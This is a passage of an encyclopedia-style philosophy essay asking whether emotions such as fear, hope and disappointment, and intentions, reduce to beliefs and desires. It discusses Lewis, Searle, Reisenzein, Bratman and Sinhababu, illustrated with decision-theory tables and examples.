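# Are all mental states beliefs and desires? Belief-desire, intentionality-first and rationality-first theories of mind

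## Beliefs, desires, intentionality and rationality

Someone can believe that it will rain, want it to rain, dread the rain, plan a day around it, or feel low on a grey morning without feeling low about anything. Philosophers of mind ask what makes all of these states mental, and whether some of them are made out of others. On one influential proposal, belief and desire are basic, and dreading, planning and the rest are arrangements of those two. A rival approach begins with the fact that beliefs, desires and many other states are about something. A third begins with rationality. On this approach, we find out what someone believes and wants by working out which beliefs and desires would make sense of what they do.

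### Attitudes and their contents

Pia hopes that it will rain. The *content* of her state is that it will rain, and her *attitude* to that content is hope. Her neighbour may fear that it will rain and a forecaster may believe it, so people can have different attitudes to the same content. Such contents are propositions, which are true or false regardless of the language used to express them. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Galileo and a modern English speaker both believe that the earth moves, although Galileo might have said so in Italian.

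A *belief* is a state of taking something to be so, and it is correct if the world is that way. A *desire* is a state of wanting something to be so, and it is satisfied if the world comes to be that way. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. If Pia believes that it is raining and finds the street dry, her belief is mistaken and she ought to drop it. If she wants rain and finds the street dry, she has made no mistake, and the world would have to change to satisfy her desire.

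Most other attitudes seem to have the same direction of fit as either belief or desire. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups suspecting and expecting with belief, and wishing and hoping with desire. But grouping attitudes this way doesn't show that they reduce to beliefs and desires. A suspicion may have the same direction of fit as a belief because it is a weak belief, or it may be a separate state that happens to have the same direction of fit.

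*Intentionality* is the property of being about or directed at something. Robert's belief that Ronald Reagan is President, an example from Searle's *Intentionality and its Place in Nature*, has intentionality because it is about Reagan. The term is easily confused with *intention*, which is a state of being settled on doing something, such as going to the shop this afternoon. Intentions have intentionality, but so do beliefs and hopes, and a person can believe or hope something without being settled on doing anything. Searle's *Intentionality* (1983) and Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) both capitalise the technical term, which makes the two slightly easier to tell apart. Intention also matters in its own right. Zaibert recalls in *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality* that Searle thought it "perhaps the hardest case of all" for anyone hoping to analyse every intentional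 state into beliefs and desires.

### How a belief and a desire explain an action

Mr Xi gets up and heads for the fridge. When asked why, he says that he is thirsty and that there is a drink in there. He has cited a desire and a belief, and the explanation needs both. He would look elsewhere if he thought the fridge was empty, and he would stay where he was if he didn't want a drink. Beliefs and desires also help us predict what people will do. Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she is coming to the party, so his friends can expect him to stay at home.

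Philosophers disagree about what kind of explanation this is. Elizabeth Anscombe and others influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein held that Xi's reason makes sense of his walk, or justifies it, without causing it. Donald Davidson held that the reason also causes the walk, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that his view was dominant by the start of this century.

The scheme needs refining because desires compete. A thirsty man may stay on the couch because he wants to rest more than he wants to drink. Beliefs also vary in strength. Decision theory represents the strength of a belief as a *credence*, a probability between 0 and 1, and the strength of a desire as a *utility*, a number for how strongly the person desires an outcome. Suppose someone is setting out on a long walk with a credence of 0.3 that it will rain. Carrying an umbrella has a utility of 8 for her in any weather,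 walking without one has a utility of 10 if it stays dry, and getting wet has a utility of 0.

| | Rain (credence 0.3) | No rain (credence 0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 7 |

The last column comes from a general formula, here in the form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*:

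$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

The expected utility of an act $A$ is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes $o$, each multiplied by the probability of $o$ given $A$. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 8 = 8, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, so she takes it.

The plain version of the scheme would have trouble explaining this walker's behavior. If she has any all-or-nothing belief about the weather, it's that the day will stay dry, yet she sensibly carries the umbrella. Her belief and her desire also affect the decision separately. If her utilities stay fixed, leaving the umbrella at home becomes the better choice once her credence in rain drops below 0.2. If her credence stays at 0.3 but the umbrella becomes more of a nuisance, so that carrying it is worth 6 instead of 8, she should leave it behind, since leaving it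 has an expected utility of 7. She still ranks the outcomes in the same order (dry and unburdened, then burdened, then wet), so a ranking of what someone wants isn't enough to settle what she should do. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, so doubling every utility in the table would leave the decision unchanged.

### Lewis's hope

If belief and desire explain so much of what people do, they may also explain the rest of the mind. In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) imagines coming to know the mind of a man called Karl from a complete physical description of him. The only attitudes he sets out to discover are Karl's beliefs and desires, each held to some degree at some time. He justifies this in a parenthesis, where he hopes that all other attitudes will turn out to be "patterns of belief and desire, actual or potential". If some do not, he adds, they should go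 on the list of things to discover about Karl as well, so his project does not depend on that hope being true.

Piper, in *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation*, calls the Lewis of 1974 somewhat tentative and contrasts him with a bolder passage from 1988, in which Lewis claims the right to use "desire" for "the entire range of states that move us". Lewis granted there that the claim that desires in this inclusive sense move people might be a trivial truth, though still a truth. Piper replies, citing Humpty Dumpty, that anyone may use words as they like. The reply is fair, because if a sense of duty counts as a desire simply because it moves people, reducing duty to desire teaches us nothing about duty. The programme is interesting only if "desire" keeps its narrower meaning of wanting something to be so.

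In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis (1994) treats what had been a hope as an open question. He asks how far other states with content, such as wondering, need separate treatment, and how far they reduce to patterns in belief and desire together with something contentless, such as a feeling that is not about anything. This changes the proposal as well as its tone, because an account of fear that includes a pang of feeling uses a third ingredient besides belief and desire.

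Theories of mind differ in how many basic attitudes they posit to explain all the others. Lewis (1974) hoped that two, belief and desire, would be enough. Those who find that intention or fear resists analysis posit three or more. Some philosophers posit only one, because they take desires to be beliefs of a certain kind. Verdejo (2020) lists this view among rival accounts of desire, alongside accounts in terms of direction of fit, dispositions and how things appear to the person. Anyone who tries to reduce other attitudes to belief and desire is therefore relying on a notion of desire that is itself disputed.

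### What a reduction must deliver

For example, is wondering whether the shop is open just having no settled belief either way and wanting to know?

The conditions have to be *necessary*, so that everyone who wonders meets them. An idle passenger who wonders how many people in the carriage are called John, and who wouldn't cross the aisle to find out, is at least awkward for the proposal. They also have to be *sufficient*, so that everyone who meets them is wondering. Here the proposal does worse. A woman may have wanted for years to know whether she was adopted and yet be wholly absorbed, this afternoon, in a game of tennis. She lacks the belief and has the desire, but she isn't wondering about anything except her opponent's serve. The obvious repair is to add that she must be asking herself the question. But asking oneself whether something is so looks like wondering under another name,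 and then the analysis is *circular*. (Even "want to know" needs care. If knowing is a further attitude, somebody owes an analysis of that as well.)

A reduction also has to explain what the state does. People who wonder whether the shop is open look it up, ring, or walk past. A desire to know, with a belief about how to find out, explains this behaviour well, which is the proposal's main strength. A formula that matched every case of wondering but didn't explain why people who wonder try to find out would identify something that accompanies wondering, not wondering itself.

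Circularity threatens belief and desire too, because what a belief leads someone to do depends on what she wants, and what a desire leads her to do depends on what she believes. Lewis's remedy is to define such states together, so that no definition presupposes another. If common sense has names for three mental states, L, M and N, and the typical causes and effects of each include the others, Lewis doesn't define L first. He writes down the whole pattern of causes and effects, including stimuli and behaviour, and lets L, M and N name the members of whichever trio of states fits that pattern.

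This remedy creates a problem for the belief-desire programme. Defining fear together with belief and desire removes the circularity, but it gives fear as good a claim to be fundamental as they have. To reduce fear to belief and desire, one has to define those two without mentioning fear, and then define fear in terms of them.

Lewis thought that a state can deserve the name if it comes near enough to the role that common sense describes, and that there is no sharp cutoff for what counts as near enough. By that standard, a single bizarre counterexample does little damage to a reduction, but a whole class of everyday cases that the formula gets wrong does much more.

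Lewis also pursued a separate project, reducing belief and desire themselves to physical facts. *Reduction of Mind* argues that a mental state M is, by analysis, whatever occupies a certain causal role, meaning whatever has certain typical causes and effects. Science discovers that a physical state P occupies that role, so M is P. The analysis alone leaves open whether the occupant is a pattern of neural activity or of charges on a silicon chip. We need evidence to establish that in humans it is neural activity.

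Either project could succeed without the other. Fear might have its own causal role, filled by its own neural state, and so be physical without being a pattern of beliefs and desires. And someone who thinks that minds are not physical can still hold that fearing consists in believing and wanting. In *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, Pautz restates Lewis's question about Karl as a question about how non-intentional facts fix intentional ones. Pautz's Karl also has mental states that Lewis did not ask about, such as experiencing a tomato and worrying that democracy is in trouble.

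### Three starting points

A philosopher who starts from belief and desire takes the two as given, at least for now, and tries to build every other mental state from them, one at a time. The philosopher starts with these two because they already explain action, and decision theory describes precisely how. Lewis calls decision theory, without its frills, "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons".

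Intentionality-first theories start from the question of what it is for a mental state to be about something. The modern discussion goes back to Franz Brentano, who claimed in 1874 that every mental phenomenon is about something (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Crane also holds that all mental states are intentional, whereas Searle exempts some, such as undirected anxiety. On this approach, belief and desire are two attitudes among many. Fear need not be made up of beliefs and desires, as long as one can say what it is directed at and how it differs from other attitudes toward the same thing.

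Rationality-first philosophers consider a system's behaviour before asking what the system is made of or whether anything in it resembles a stored belief. Dennett defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, along with hopes, fears and hunches. He later called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance.

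A philosopher can take more than one of these routes. Lewis hopes to reduce other attitudes to belief and desire, but he works out which beliefs and desires a person has largely by asking what would make that person rational. A full reduction of the mind to belief and desire also relies on intentionality. Its simplest defence claims that every mental state is about something, that every state that is about something is an attitude to a proposition, and that every attitude to a proposition is some pattern of belief and desire. Critics dispute the first two claims as well as the third. Some philosophers reject the first because they think that sensations and moods are about nothing, and others reject the second because they think that a state can be about something without having a proposition as its content.

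### Two senses of "rational"

Philosophers distinguish *structural* rationality, which is coherence among a person's attitudes, from *substantive* rationality, which is having beliefs and aims that there is good reason to have. Suppose someone intends to shop for groceries today and believes that to do so she must get on her bike now, but does not intend to get on her bike. Her attitudes are incoherent, and one can tell this without knowing whether she needs groceries or owns a car. A man who bets his life savings on a horse may be perfectly coherent, but people call him irrational because there are strong reasons against the bet. Both examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), which also adapts one from Stephen Darwall. In that example, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this calls for a cleaver, yet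 does not intend to use a cleaver. Jo is incoherent, but it would be odd to conclude that Jo has a good reason to pick up the cleaver.

Some philosophers doubt that the two kinds of failure are distinct. One proposal is that attitudes are incoherent just when no situation could give a person good reasons for all of them. Critics reply with a variation on the groceries example. Suppose the shopper's reasons permit the trip without requiring it. Then it may be reasonable for her to intend to go, to believe that she needs the bike, and to have no intention of riding it, if each attitude is considered separately, but the three together are still incoherent. Fogal and Worsnip, in *Which Reasons? Which Rationality?*, defend the view that the distinction is fundamental.

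The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents decision theory as a minimal account of rationality, concerned with how attitudes fit together. It sets aside whether the beliefs are reasonable and the values appropriate. For example, every forecast might put the chance of rain at 90 per cent while the walker, who has read them all, keeps her credence in rain at 0.3 for no reason. Her choice of the umbrella would still maximise her expected utility, even though her credence is unreasonable.

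If we assign beliefs and desires by asking what would make an agent rational, the result depends heavily on whether "rational" means coherent or reasonable. Coherence alone rules out little. The walker who takes her umbrella may want to stay dry, or she may want to get soaked and believe that carrying an umbrella brings on rain. Both explanations make her coherent. We have reason to prefer the first only if we also assume that people mostly believe and want what it is reasonable for them to believe and want. Lewis therefore imposes both requirements on any account of Karl's beliefs and desires.

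## Fear, hope and disappointment

Emotions such as disappointment are a natural first test of Lewis's hope because they involve an obvious belief and desire. A woman who is disappointed that a concert is cancelled believes that it is cancelled, and she wanted it to go ahead. If she didn't believe this, or didn't care, she wouldn't be disappointed. So disappointment requires a belief and a desire, but a reduction also has to show that it requires nothing else.

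### Searle's formulas

In the first chapter of *Intentionality*, Searle writes out analyses of this kind in a shorthand, with Bel for belief, Des for desire, ~ for "not" and ◊ for "it is possible that". His analyses of fearing and of being sorry are:

$$\text{Fear}(p) \rightarrow \text{Bel}(\Diamond p)\ \&\ \text{Des}(\sim p)$$

$$\text{Sorry}(p) \rightarrow \text{Bel}(p)\ \&\ \text{Des}(\sim p)$$

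Someone who fears that a dam will burst believes that it may burst and wants it not to. A man who is sorry that he stepped on a stranger's foot believes that he stepped on it and wishes he hadn't. Someone who is disappointed that something happened believes that it happened, wishes it hadn't, and earlier believed that it wouldn't.

Anyone who fears something believes it is possible and wants it not to happen, but someone can have that belief and desire without fear. A commuter may believe that his train could be two minutes late, and prefer it to be on time, without being afraid. This can be true even when the stakes are high. A test pilot may think a crash quite possible and want very badly to avoid one, yet still climb into the cockpit calmly. Searle accepts this. He claims that every intentional state contains a belief or a desire or both, but he thinks it obviously false that every such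 state reduces to them.

The weaker claim is enough for Searle's purpose. Baumgartner and Klawitter note in *Intentionality of perception*, in their outline of his theory, that sorrow and joy have no direction of fit. The man who is sorry about the foot isn't offering an opinion that could be false, and he isn't trying to bring anything about. This is awkward for Searle, who explains how mental states are about the world largely in terms of direction of fit. His solution is that the sorrow contains a belief and a desire, each with its own direction of fit, and is about the world through them. For that to work, the belief and the desire have to be present, but they don't have to be the whole of the sorrow.

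### The belief-desire theory of emotion

Other writers have tried to get more out of the same materials. Joel Marks and O. H. Green defended a belief-desire theory of emotion in philosophy, and the psychologist Reisenzein (2009), in *Emotions as metarepresentational states of mind*, sets it out as a list of formulas. His example is Mary, who wants a Mr Schroiber to become chancellor. She watches the news, comes to believe firmly that he has won, and is happy that he has. (It can also happen in the other order. She might hear the result first, and begin to want it only when she reads his programme.) Changing what Mary believes and wants yields the other basic emotions:

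| Emotion | What Mary believes now | What she wants | What she believed before | Strength rises with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy that he won | Certain that he won | That he win | | Desire |
| Sorrow that he won | Certain that he won | That he not win | | Aversion |
| Hope that he will win | Uncertain | That he win | | Credence × desire |
| Fear that he will win | Uncertain | That he not win | | Credence × aversion |
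| Disappointment that he lost | Certain that he lost | That he win | That he might well win | Earlier credence × desire |
| Relief that he lost | Certain that he lost | That he not win | That he might well win | Earlier credence × aversion |

Surprise is also on the list, but unlike the others, it needs no desire, only an earlier belief that turns out wrong.

The last column lets the theory explain the commuter's case. His aversion to a two-minute delay is so slight that multiplying it by any credence gives a result close to zero, so the theory predicts a fear too faint to notice. Grading also improves on Searle's account of disappointment. Someone who holds one of the ten tickets in a raffle never believed that he would win, so by Searle's analysis he can't be disappointed when he loses. Reisenzein's formula makes him slightly disappointed, in line with his earlier credence of 0.1, which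 seems closer to how people feel about raffles. The test pilot remains a problem because his credence and his aversion are both high.

The formulas also need a zero point for utility, which decision theory doesn't supply. Subtracting 9 from every utility in the umbrella example leaves the walker's decision unchanged, although the utility of being dry with an umbrella falls from 8 to −1. But Reisenzein uses the sign of a desire to separate joy from sorrow and hope from fear, with zero standing for indifference. On his account, the subtraction would make the walker sorry to be dry under her umbrella instead of pleased. The utilities that explain her choices therefore don't determine how she feels about the outcome.

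Most of the remaining variety among emotions comes from what the beliefs and desires are about. Reisenzein and Junge (2011) treat pity, envy and Schadenfreude as kinds of joy or sorrow about other people's fortunes, so that envy is sorrow at someone else's good luck. Guilt would similarly be sorrow at having broken a norm one wanted to keep. That can't be quite right, because a driver who wanted to keep to the speed limit only to avoid a fine may be sorry he broke it without feeling guilty. The theorist can reply that guilt requires wanting to comply for its own sake. The reply is fair because it changes the content of the desire without adding a new attitude.

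### A test with lotteries

Reisenzein and Junge tested some of the formulas in 2006. Participants played a lottery for money, with wins and losses that varied in size and probability. They rated how surprised, disappointed and relieved each outcome made them.

The formulas make specific predictions about such a game. Suppose a player's desire grows in proportion to the sum of money. Failing to win €10 when the chance was 90 per cent should then disappoint her as much as failing to win €90 when the chance was 10 per cent, because the probability multiplied by the sum is €9 in both cases. But she should be much more surprised to miss the €10, since surprise depends only on how strongly she had expected to win. Reisenzein reports that the ratings supported the theory's predictions, even for individual participants. He also cites a brain-imaging study from the same year, in which Yacubian and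 colleagues found that unexpected lottery outcomes changed activity in the ventral striatum and the amygdala, two regions associated with emotion, in proportion to the gap between the expected and the actual result.

This is decent evidence that disappointment and relief depend on both credence and stakes. It has less to do with hope and fear, which people feel before the draw. It also can't easily distinguish the belief-desire theory from its main rival in psychology, according to which emotions come from believing that something has happened and judging it good or bad. A player who wants €90 more than €10 also judges €90 to be better, so the two theories predict much the same ratings.

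Against the rival view, Reisenzein argues that most people believe they are healthy and judge this to be very good for them, yet the thought rarely brings them noticeable joy. He attributes this to their having had what they wanted for a long time. But the example is also a problem for his own view. A healthy woman still believes that she is healthy and presumably still wants to be, so she has both the belief and the desire, yet she feels little. She lacks the change that comes with just having found out that she is healthy.

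### Is the emotion the combination or its effect?

Belief-desire theorists disagree about how emotions are related to beliefs and desires. Marks identified an emotion with a combination of beliefs and desires that includes a strong desire. Reisenzein follows the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong in holding that the belief and the desire *cause* the emotion, which is a further mental state. He posits an inborn mechanism that works rather like a sense organ but registers changes in the person's own beliefs and desires. It responds when she learns that she has got what she wanted, or that something she believed is false.

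A mechanism that registers changes explains the healthy woman well, since it would have responded only on the day the test results came back. It also makes sense of a violinist who takes a beta-blocker before an audition. She still thinks she may fail and badly wants not to. If the drug steadies her hands and leaves her less afraid, then something other than her beliefs and desires has changed. Marks could say that she is as afraid as before but feels it less, but this is hard to accept if she sincerely says that the fear has gone. The causal version can treat the test pilot the same way, as someone in whom the usual causes don't have their usual effect.

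But the causal version doesn't reduce fear to belief and desire. If a belief and a desire cause fear, fear doesn't consist of them, just as a bruise doesn't consist of the fall that caused it. Reisenzein can say a lot about when people feel afraid and how strongly, but on this version fear is still a third kind of mental state, in addition to belief and desire.

### Two patients with the same chance

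A doctor gives two patients with the same illness a 10 per cent chance of recovery each. Both accept the figure and have equally strong desires to recover, but one hopes to recover and the other despairs. If hoping for something were just wanting it while thinking it possible but not certain, both patients would be hoping.

Reisenzein's formula doesn't distinguish the two patients, because it gives them the same levels of hope and fear. Suppose each patient's desire to recover has a strength of 100. Each patient's hope of recovering is then 0.1 × 100 = 10. Wanting to recover also means being averse to not recovering, so each patient's fear of not recovering is 0.9 × 100 = 90. These figures may be sensible for people with a poor prognosis.

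A defender of the reduction could say that the case is impossible as described. Perhaps the despairing patient secretly thinks his chances are worse than 10 per cent, or has protected himself by caring less. No doubt this is sometimes true, but to insist that it always is, the defender needs evidence besides the despair. There may also be evidence to the contrary. If the despairing patient goes through the same gruelling treatment as the other patient and gives up as much for it, his choices suggest that his credence and desire are what he says they are.

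Philosophers have therefore looked for something to add to belief and desire. Luc Bovens proposes that hoping also involves attention, in that the hopeful person pictures the outcome. The hopeful patient keeps imagining her first walk after she leaves hospital, while the other patient keeps thinking about the 90 per cent. This is a familiar difference between hopeful people and despairing ones. But picturing a walk is neither believing that it will happen nor wanting it to, so Bovens's account requires imagination as well as belief and desire. One could try to explain the picturing by a further desire to think about recovery. But the despairing patient may have that desire too, and find that he can't think about recovery, or that he does so constantly and it makes him feel worse.

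Philip Pettit emphasises planning instead. A hopeful person acts and organises her life as if she could count on the good outcome, or as if it were at least more likely than she thinks. She renews her season ticket and signs up for an evening class in the spring. Whether this adds a third ingredient depends on whether plans are themselves beliefs and desires, which is disputed. But not all hope requires planning, since someone who hopes that a friend got home safely last night may have nothing to plan.

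On Adrienne Martin's account, the patients differ in how they treat the chance as a *reason*. The hopeful patient takes 10 per cent to be enough to justify looking forward to recovery and making some plans around it, and the despairing one doesn't. This looks like the best prospect for reducing hope to belief and desire, since taking something to be a good enough reason might simply be a belief. The patients would then differ in a belief, though not in their belief about the odds. But a despairing patient can sincerely tell his family that 10 per cent is plenty of reason to hope, and still despair. If so, he believes the chance is a good enough reason but can't live by that belief, so treating it as a reason has to be more than believing that it is one.

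All three repairs can be read as partial descriptions of a single pattern. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, argues that having an attitude is mainly a matter of matching a typical profile of behaviour, thought and feeling, closely enough and in the respects that matter. He counts hope and fear as attitudes, alongside belief and desire. On this view, picturing recovery, making plans and treating the odds as encouraging would all belong to the profile for hope, and a hopeful person could lack one of them, as the friend waiting for news does. This handles the examples more easily than any single added condition, but only by giving up on building hope out of belief and desire, because the profile for hope includes feelings and habits of thought that aren't part of either.

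### The harmless spider

Aristotle held in the *Rhetoric* that nobody fears things that seem unable to harm them (quoted in Corral Cuartas 2017, *En busca de la dimensión intencional de las emociones y los estados*). Many people who are afraid of spiders are counterexamples. Ana, for example, knows that the spider in her bath is harmless. She tells visitors so, and lets her small son pick it up. But when it moves she jumps, and she won't use the bathroom until it has gone.

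The two patients are a problem only for those who think that a belief and a desire are *enough* for hope. Ana's fear is a problem for Searle too, because he thinks that fear always includes a belief, and she seems to have stayed afraid after losing hers. Strictly, his formula requires only that she believe harm is *possible*, and she may concede that almost anything is possible. But she would concede the same about the bath mat, which she doesn't fear.

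Reisenzein's formula would let a tiny credence produce real fear if the aversion were large enough. Suppose Ana gives a one-in-a-million chance to a nasty spider bite, and her aversion to it is 10,000. The product is 0.01. Suppose she also gives a one-in-100,000 chance to a serious crash on the drive to work, and her aversion to that is 100,000. This product is 1, so she should be far more afraid of the drive than of the spider. Yet the drive doesn't frighten her. The numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would raise the same problem, because people who fear spiders are often calm about things they know to be more dangerous.

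Ana fears the spider but doesn't believe it is dangerous, although some would say that she does deep down. Her jumping is some evidence for that belief, but letting her son hold the spider is strong evidence against it. If she believed both that the spider is harmless and that it is dangerous, she would be contradicting herself and ought to give up one of the two beliefs. But she has no belief to give up, and another lecture on house spiders won't help her because she already agrees with everything in it. Schwitzgebel's profiles give a sensible result here, because Ana fits the profile for fear much better than the profile for believing that a spider is dangerous. Apart from the jumping and the avoidance, she does almost nothing typical of someone with that belief. She doesn't warn anyone, and she isn't surprised when her son comes to no harm.

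A better defence is that Ana may be afraid that the spider will run over her foot, rather than that it will hurt her. She thinks this quite likely and very much wants it not to happen, so the formula fits her, as it probably fits many people. The defence works less well if the spider is in a sealed glass tank. Ana is then certain that it can't touch her, but she may still be afraid. The defender could reply that she objects simply to being near the spider. But she is certain that she is near it, and according to the formula, aversion combined with certainty should make her sorry, not afraid. The defender needs an uncertain event for her fear to be about, and there may not be one.

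Or fear might need only something weaker than belief. People are frightened for characters in films without believing that anyone is in danger. Meinong proposed that emotions can rest on *assumptions*, which have a content as beliefs do but involve less commitment to its truth, and Reisenzein (2012) builds this idea into his model. Perhaps Ana can't help assuming, or imagining, that the spider is about to hurt her, which would explain why facts about spiders don't help. But assuming is a third attitude, and unless someone can show that it is itself some pattern of belief and desire, those two are no longer enough to explain her fear.

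The last option is to say that some fear doesn't involve belief at all. Corral Cuartas describes emotions as a bodily, non-conceptual awareness of a situation, mostly involuntary, which prepares an animal to defend itself or escape before it has deliberated. That sounds very like Ana in the bathroom, but much less like someone who fears that inflation will erode her savings, since she couldn't have that fear without beliefs about prices. There may well be two kinds of fear. A defender of the belief-desire analysis could apply it to the fear of inflation and not to the fear of spiders, and Reisenzein does limit his claims to a core set of emotions. By Lewis's standard, a reduction can survive a bizarre exception or two, but fear of harmless spiders is hardly bizarre, since it is one of the first examples of fear that most people would give.

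### Where the feeling comes in

The analyses so far leave out feelings, which William James took to be the emotion itself. In the passages that Corral Cuartas quotes, James argues that if we imagine a strong emotion and then take away every sensation of its bodily symptoms, only a cold, neutral, intellectual state remains. He can't conceive of fear without a racing heart, shallow breathing, trembling lips and weak legs, or of rage in someone with slack muscles and a placid face. He concludes that the bodily changes directly follow our perception of the frightening thing, and that the emotion is our feeling of those changes.

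James's argument works well for terror but badly for fears that last. A man may fear for twenty years that his business will fail, and for most of that time his heart beats normally. He has this fear even while he is asleep. Schwitzgebel counts fearing nuclear war as a way of living, which includes what a person does and thinks as well as what she feels. Bodily sensations aren't sufficient for fear either. A passenger near the top of a roller coaster may have a pounding heart and weak legs because she is thrilled. The same sensations in the passenger beside her may be fear, and what makes them fear is very plausibly that he thinks something may go wrong and wants it not to.

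So beliefs and desires distinguish emotions well, even if they leave out what emotions feel like. Some defenders of the component view try to explain the feeling by the desire, since a strong desire can itself be a felt urge. But then "desire" means more than wanting something to be so, because it already includes the feeling it was meant to explain.

In *Emotional Experience in the Computational Belief–Desire Theory of Emotion*, Reisenzein (2009) replies to James that a belief-desire theory can explain the feeling, including its quality and strength. On this view, the mechanism that registers changes in beliefs and desires produces a signal that resembles a sensation. Reisenzein thinks that Mary's happiness only seems to be about Schroiber's victory. Her belief and desire are about the victory, and the feeling they cause merely signals, without using concepts, that she has got what she wanted.

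Reisenzein's feeling is close to the contentless feeling that Lewis considered adding to belief and desire in 1994, but it carries some information, though only about the state of the person's own beliefs and desires. If he is right, belief and desire may still account for everything in an emotion that concerns the outside world. Ana's case is a problem for this version too, because her fear is directed at the spider and she has no belief in danger that would explain why.

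## Intentions and plans

Someone who intends to go to the library this afternoon is settled on going, whereas fear and hope leave open what a person will do. Intention is Searle's "hardest case" for reducing mental states to beliefs and desires, although it looks at first like one of the easiest. On the simplest analysis, intending to do something is just wanting to do it and believing that one will.

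### Wanting to act and expecting to

This analysis gets a good deal right. People who intend to go to the library usually want to go, if only to get a book, and usually expect to get there. The analysis also covers intentions that nobody has begun to act on. Davidson at first tried to explain intention through action, as acting for a reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had realized by 1978 that this left out "pure intending". For example, someone may intend to review a book that she hasn't yet opened. She hasn't done anything toward the review, but she can already want to write it and believe that she will.

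But someone can want to do something and believe that he will do it without intending to. Tom wants to tell his sister that he has lost his job, and he knows from experience that he will tell her before their evening together is over. He hasn't decided to tell her, though, and is still asking himself whether he should as he rings her doorbell, so he doesn't yet intend to.

The belief isn't necessary either. In *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, Sinhababu (2013) describes a basketball player who shoots from behind the halfway line just before time runs out. The player knows that such shots rarely go in, but he still intends to make this one, and his teammates would be upset if he told them afterwards that he hadn't intended to make it.

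### Bratman's planning theory

Michael Bratman built a theory of intention around the way decisions settle what to do. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he imagines wanting to go to Tanner, a library, at noon. He might want this more than anything else and still be considering taking the afternoon off for a concert. If he *intended* to go to Tanner, he would treat the question as settled and wouldn't reconsider it unless he learned something new.

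Intentions also lead to further planning. Someone who intends to take a bus to Tanner looks at the timetable and comes to intend to take a particular bus. Her plan was only partial, and she has to fill in the rest in time to act on it. If noon arrives and she hasn't thought about how to get there, she has failed to be rational, like the shopper who intends to buy groceries but doesn't intend to get on the bike she needs. Desires don't require us to work out the means in this way. A man can spend forty years wanting to see Antarctica and never look up a ship, without being irrational.

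Desires don't have to be consistent with each other. A person can want to be at the library at noon and also want to be at a concert then, but it is a mistake to intend both while knowing that they clash.

Bratman attributes all this to people's limited time to think. The computer scientist Martha Pollack, who worked with him, recalls in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, by Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, that he began by asking why people form intentions and plans at all. He answered that plans focus their reasoning. Someone with a plan can ignore most alternatives to it and concentrate on how to carry it out. A creature that could instantly work out the best action at every moment would have much less use for plans.

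### Two equally good roads

The features Bratman attributes to intention may not show that it is a separate state, because most intentions come with a strong desire that could explain those features. Comparing cases where the desires are equal helps show what the intention contributes.

Nadia is driving to her sister's on Saturday in an electric car that she will have to charge on the way. She can take the shore road or the inland road. They take equally long, both have plenty of charging points, and she likes them equally, so each has a utility of 10. On Thursday night she picks the shore road. On Friday she looks for charging points only along that road and doesn't compare the two roads again.

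Her utilities can't explain this, because they are 10 for each road on both Thursday and Friday. If only her liking for the two roads guided her, she would be as likely on Friday to start looking for a charging point on the inland road as on the one she picked. Only about half the people in her position would then plan for the road they had picked, when in fact nearly all of them would.

Once Nadia has booked a charging point on the shore road, that road is more convenient, which breaks the tie and gives her an ordinary reason to prefer it. The time between picking the road and making the booking is harder for the reductionist to explain. On the reductionist's view, a belief, a desire or some combination of them must preserve her choice overnight.

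### Does she want the shore road more?

Perhaps picking the shore road made Nadia want it more. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, attributes this kind of view to Robert Audi, who defended it in 1973. On this view, if you form an intention to mow someone's lawn, you come to want to mow it more than you want to do anything else. Audi (1991), in *Intention, cognitive commitment, and planning*, describes intending as both a cognitive and a motivational commitment, so it also involves a belief.

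But it is hard to say how much more she wants it. If the utility of the shore road has gone up from 10 to 10.1, she should switch as soon as it occurs to her that the café on the inland road is slightly nicer. If it has gone up to 12, she should refuse to switch for a benefit worth 1. Neither sounds like Nadia. If her sister rang and asked her to pick up a parcel on the inland road, she would happily do it, since she doesn't mind which way she goes. She is willing to take the inland road, but she isn't looking for reasons to change and resists reopening the question.

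Michael Ridge's proposal fits this better. In a 1998 paper that Sinhababu discusses, Ridge adds to the analysis a desire not to deliberate any more about the matter unless new and relevant information turns up. Sinhababu objects that desires direct our attention to whatever bears on them, so this one would make people monitor their own minds for signs of deliberation. Someone in a hurry may well do that and tell herself to stop second-guessing, but Nadia simply goes to sleep. Ridge's account also implies that someone with an idle evening ahead, who wouldn't mind thinking it over some more, has no intention at all.

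Another problem is that Nadia could satisfy a desire not to deliberate by taking either road. That desire might explain why she doesn't reconsider which road to take, but not why she takes the shore road.

### Sinhababu's reduction

Sinhababu's own account is more careful than the simple analysis. He holds that a person intends that something be so if, for some behaviour and some situation:

1. She desires that it be so.
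2. She believes that the situation will arise, and that the behaviour would then make the desired thing more likely.
3. If she came to believe that the situation had arisen, the desire and the belief would cause her to begin the behaviour, without further practical reasoning.

The intention is the desire in the first condition, and the other two conditions describe when a desire counts as an intention. Tom doesn't meet the third, because he has more reasoning to do on the doorstep. The basketball player meets all three. He needs to believe only that shooting makes a basket *more* likely, not that the ball will go in. Sinhababu calculates the force of a motive by multiplying the strength of the desire by how much the action raises the probability of satisfying it. If the player's desire has a strength of 100 and shooting raises the chance of scoring from 0 to 0.02, the force is 2, which is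 small but enough to make him shoot if no other motive is stronger.

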